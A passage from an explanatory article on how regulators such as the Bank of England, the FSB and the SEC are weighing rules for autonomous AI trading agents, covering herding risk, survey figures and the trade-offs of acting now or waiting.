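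The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's committee considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow as agents gain authority. It also said harm could arise even when every system works as intended. It remained unclear who should compensate a customer after an agent makes a bad transaction.

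In a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the financial firms that completed it used agents to support decisions under human control. Fewer firms (46%) let agents act within set restrictions, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy.

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting on good practice for AI. Its 12 practices include management oversight, testing and plans for incidents, according to Business Quarter. A firm can do all of these well and still have agents that sell at the same moment as everyone else's. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, told the G20 countries in August that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders". This is a practical problem for trading halts, because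 sellers who can't trade in one country may sell related assets in another.

The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 advised authorities to consider whether AI-driven trading requires new or modified circuit breakers. In the United States, the SEC withdrew a proposal in June 2025 that would have required brokers to deal with conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. A year later, House Democrats sent the SEC questions about herding by AI agents. Brokers' existing duties, such as those under Rule 15c3-5, also apply to agents' orders.

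### The case for waiting

The strongest reason to wait before writing rules is that agents still manage too little money to move a large stock market, and professional firms mostly keep people in charge of decisions. Rules written now would also be based on simulations of particular models. A rule designed to stop DeepSeek's agents from selling when prices fall would be pointless for Luna's, and newer models may behave differently from both.

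Early rules could also do harm. False alarms interrupt useful trading, including trades by agents that calm markets by buying after a fall. Large firms can afford registration and testing more easily than small ones, so strict requirements could leave people dependent on fewer providers. If rules make cheap agents scarce, people who bargain badly lose one of the few tools that might help them.

But waiting for a crash is risky too, because the number of agent accounts is growing quickly and habits such as automatic stop-losses are easier to change before millions of people depend on them. As a compromise, the Bank of England's staff blog suggests giving agents access that authorities can restrict or withdraw, and relaxing the controls if the fears prove exaggerated.

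There is much less reason to wait on some safeguards than on others. A broker can make agents stop trading at a loss limit instead of selling, or vary the settings of their risk rules. Either change costs little, needs no new law and can be reversed within days. A market-wide kill switch or a compulsory register of agents' owners would be much harder to undo, so regulators have better reason to wait for the results of Project Logos before deciding on those.
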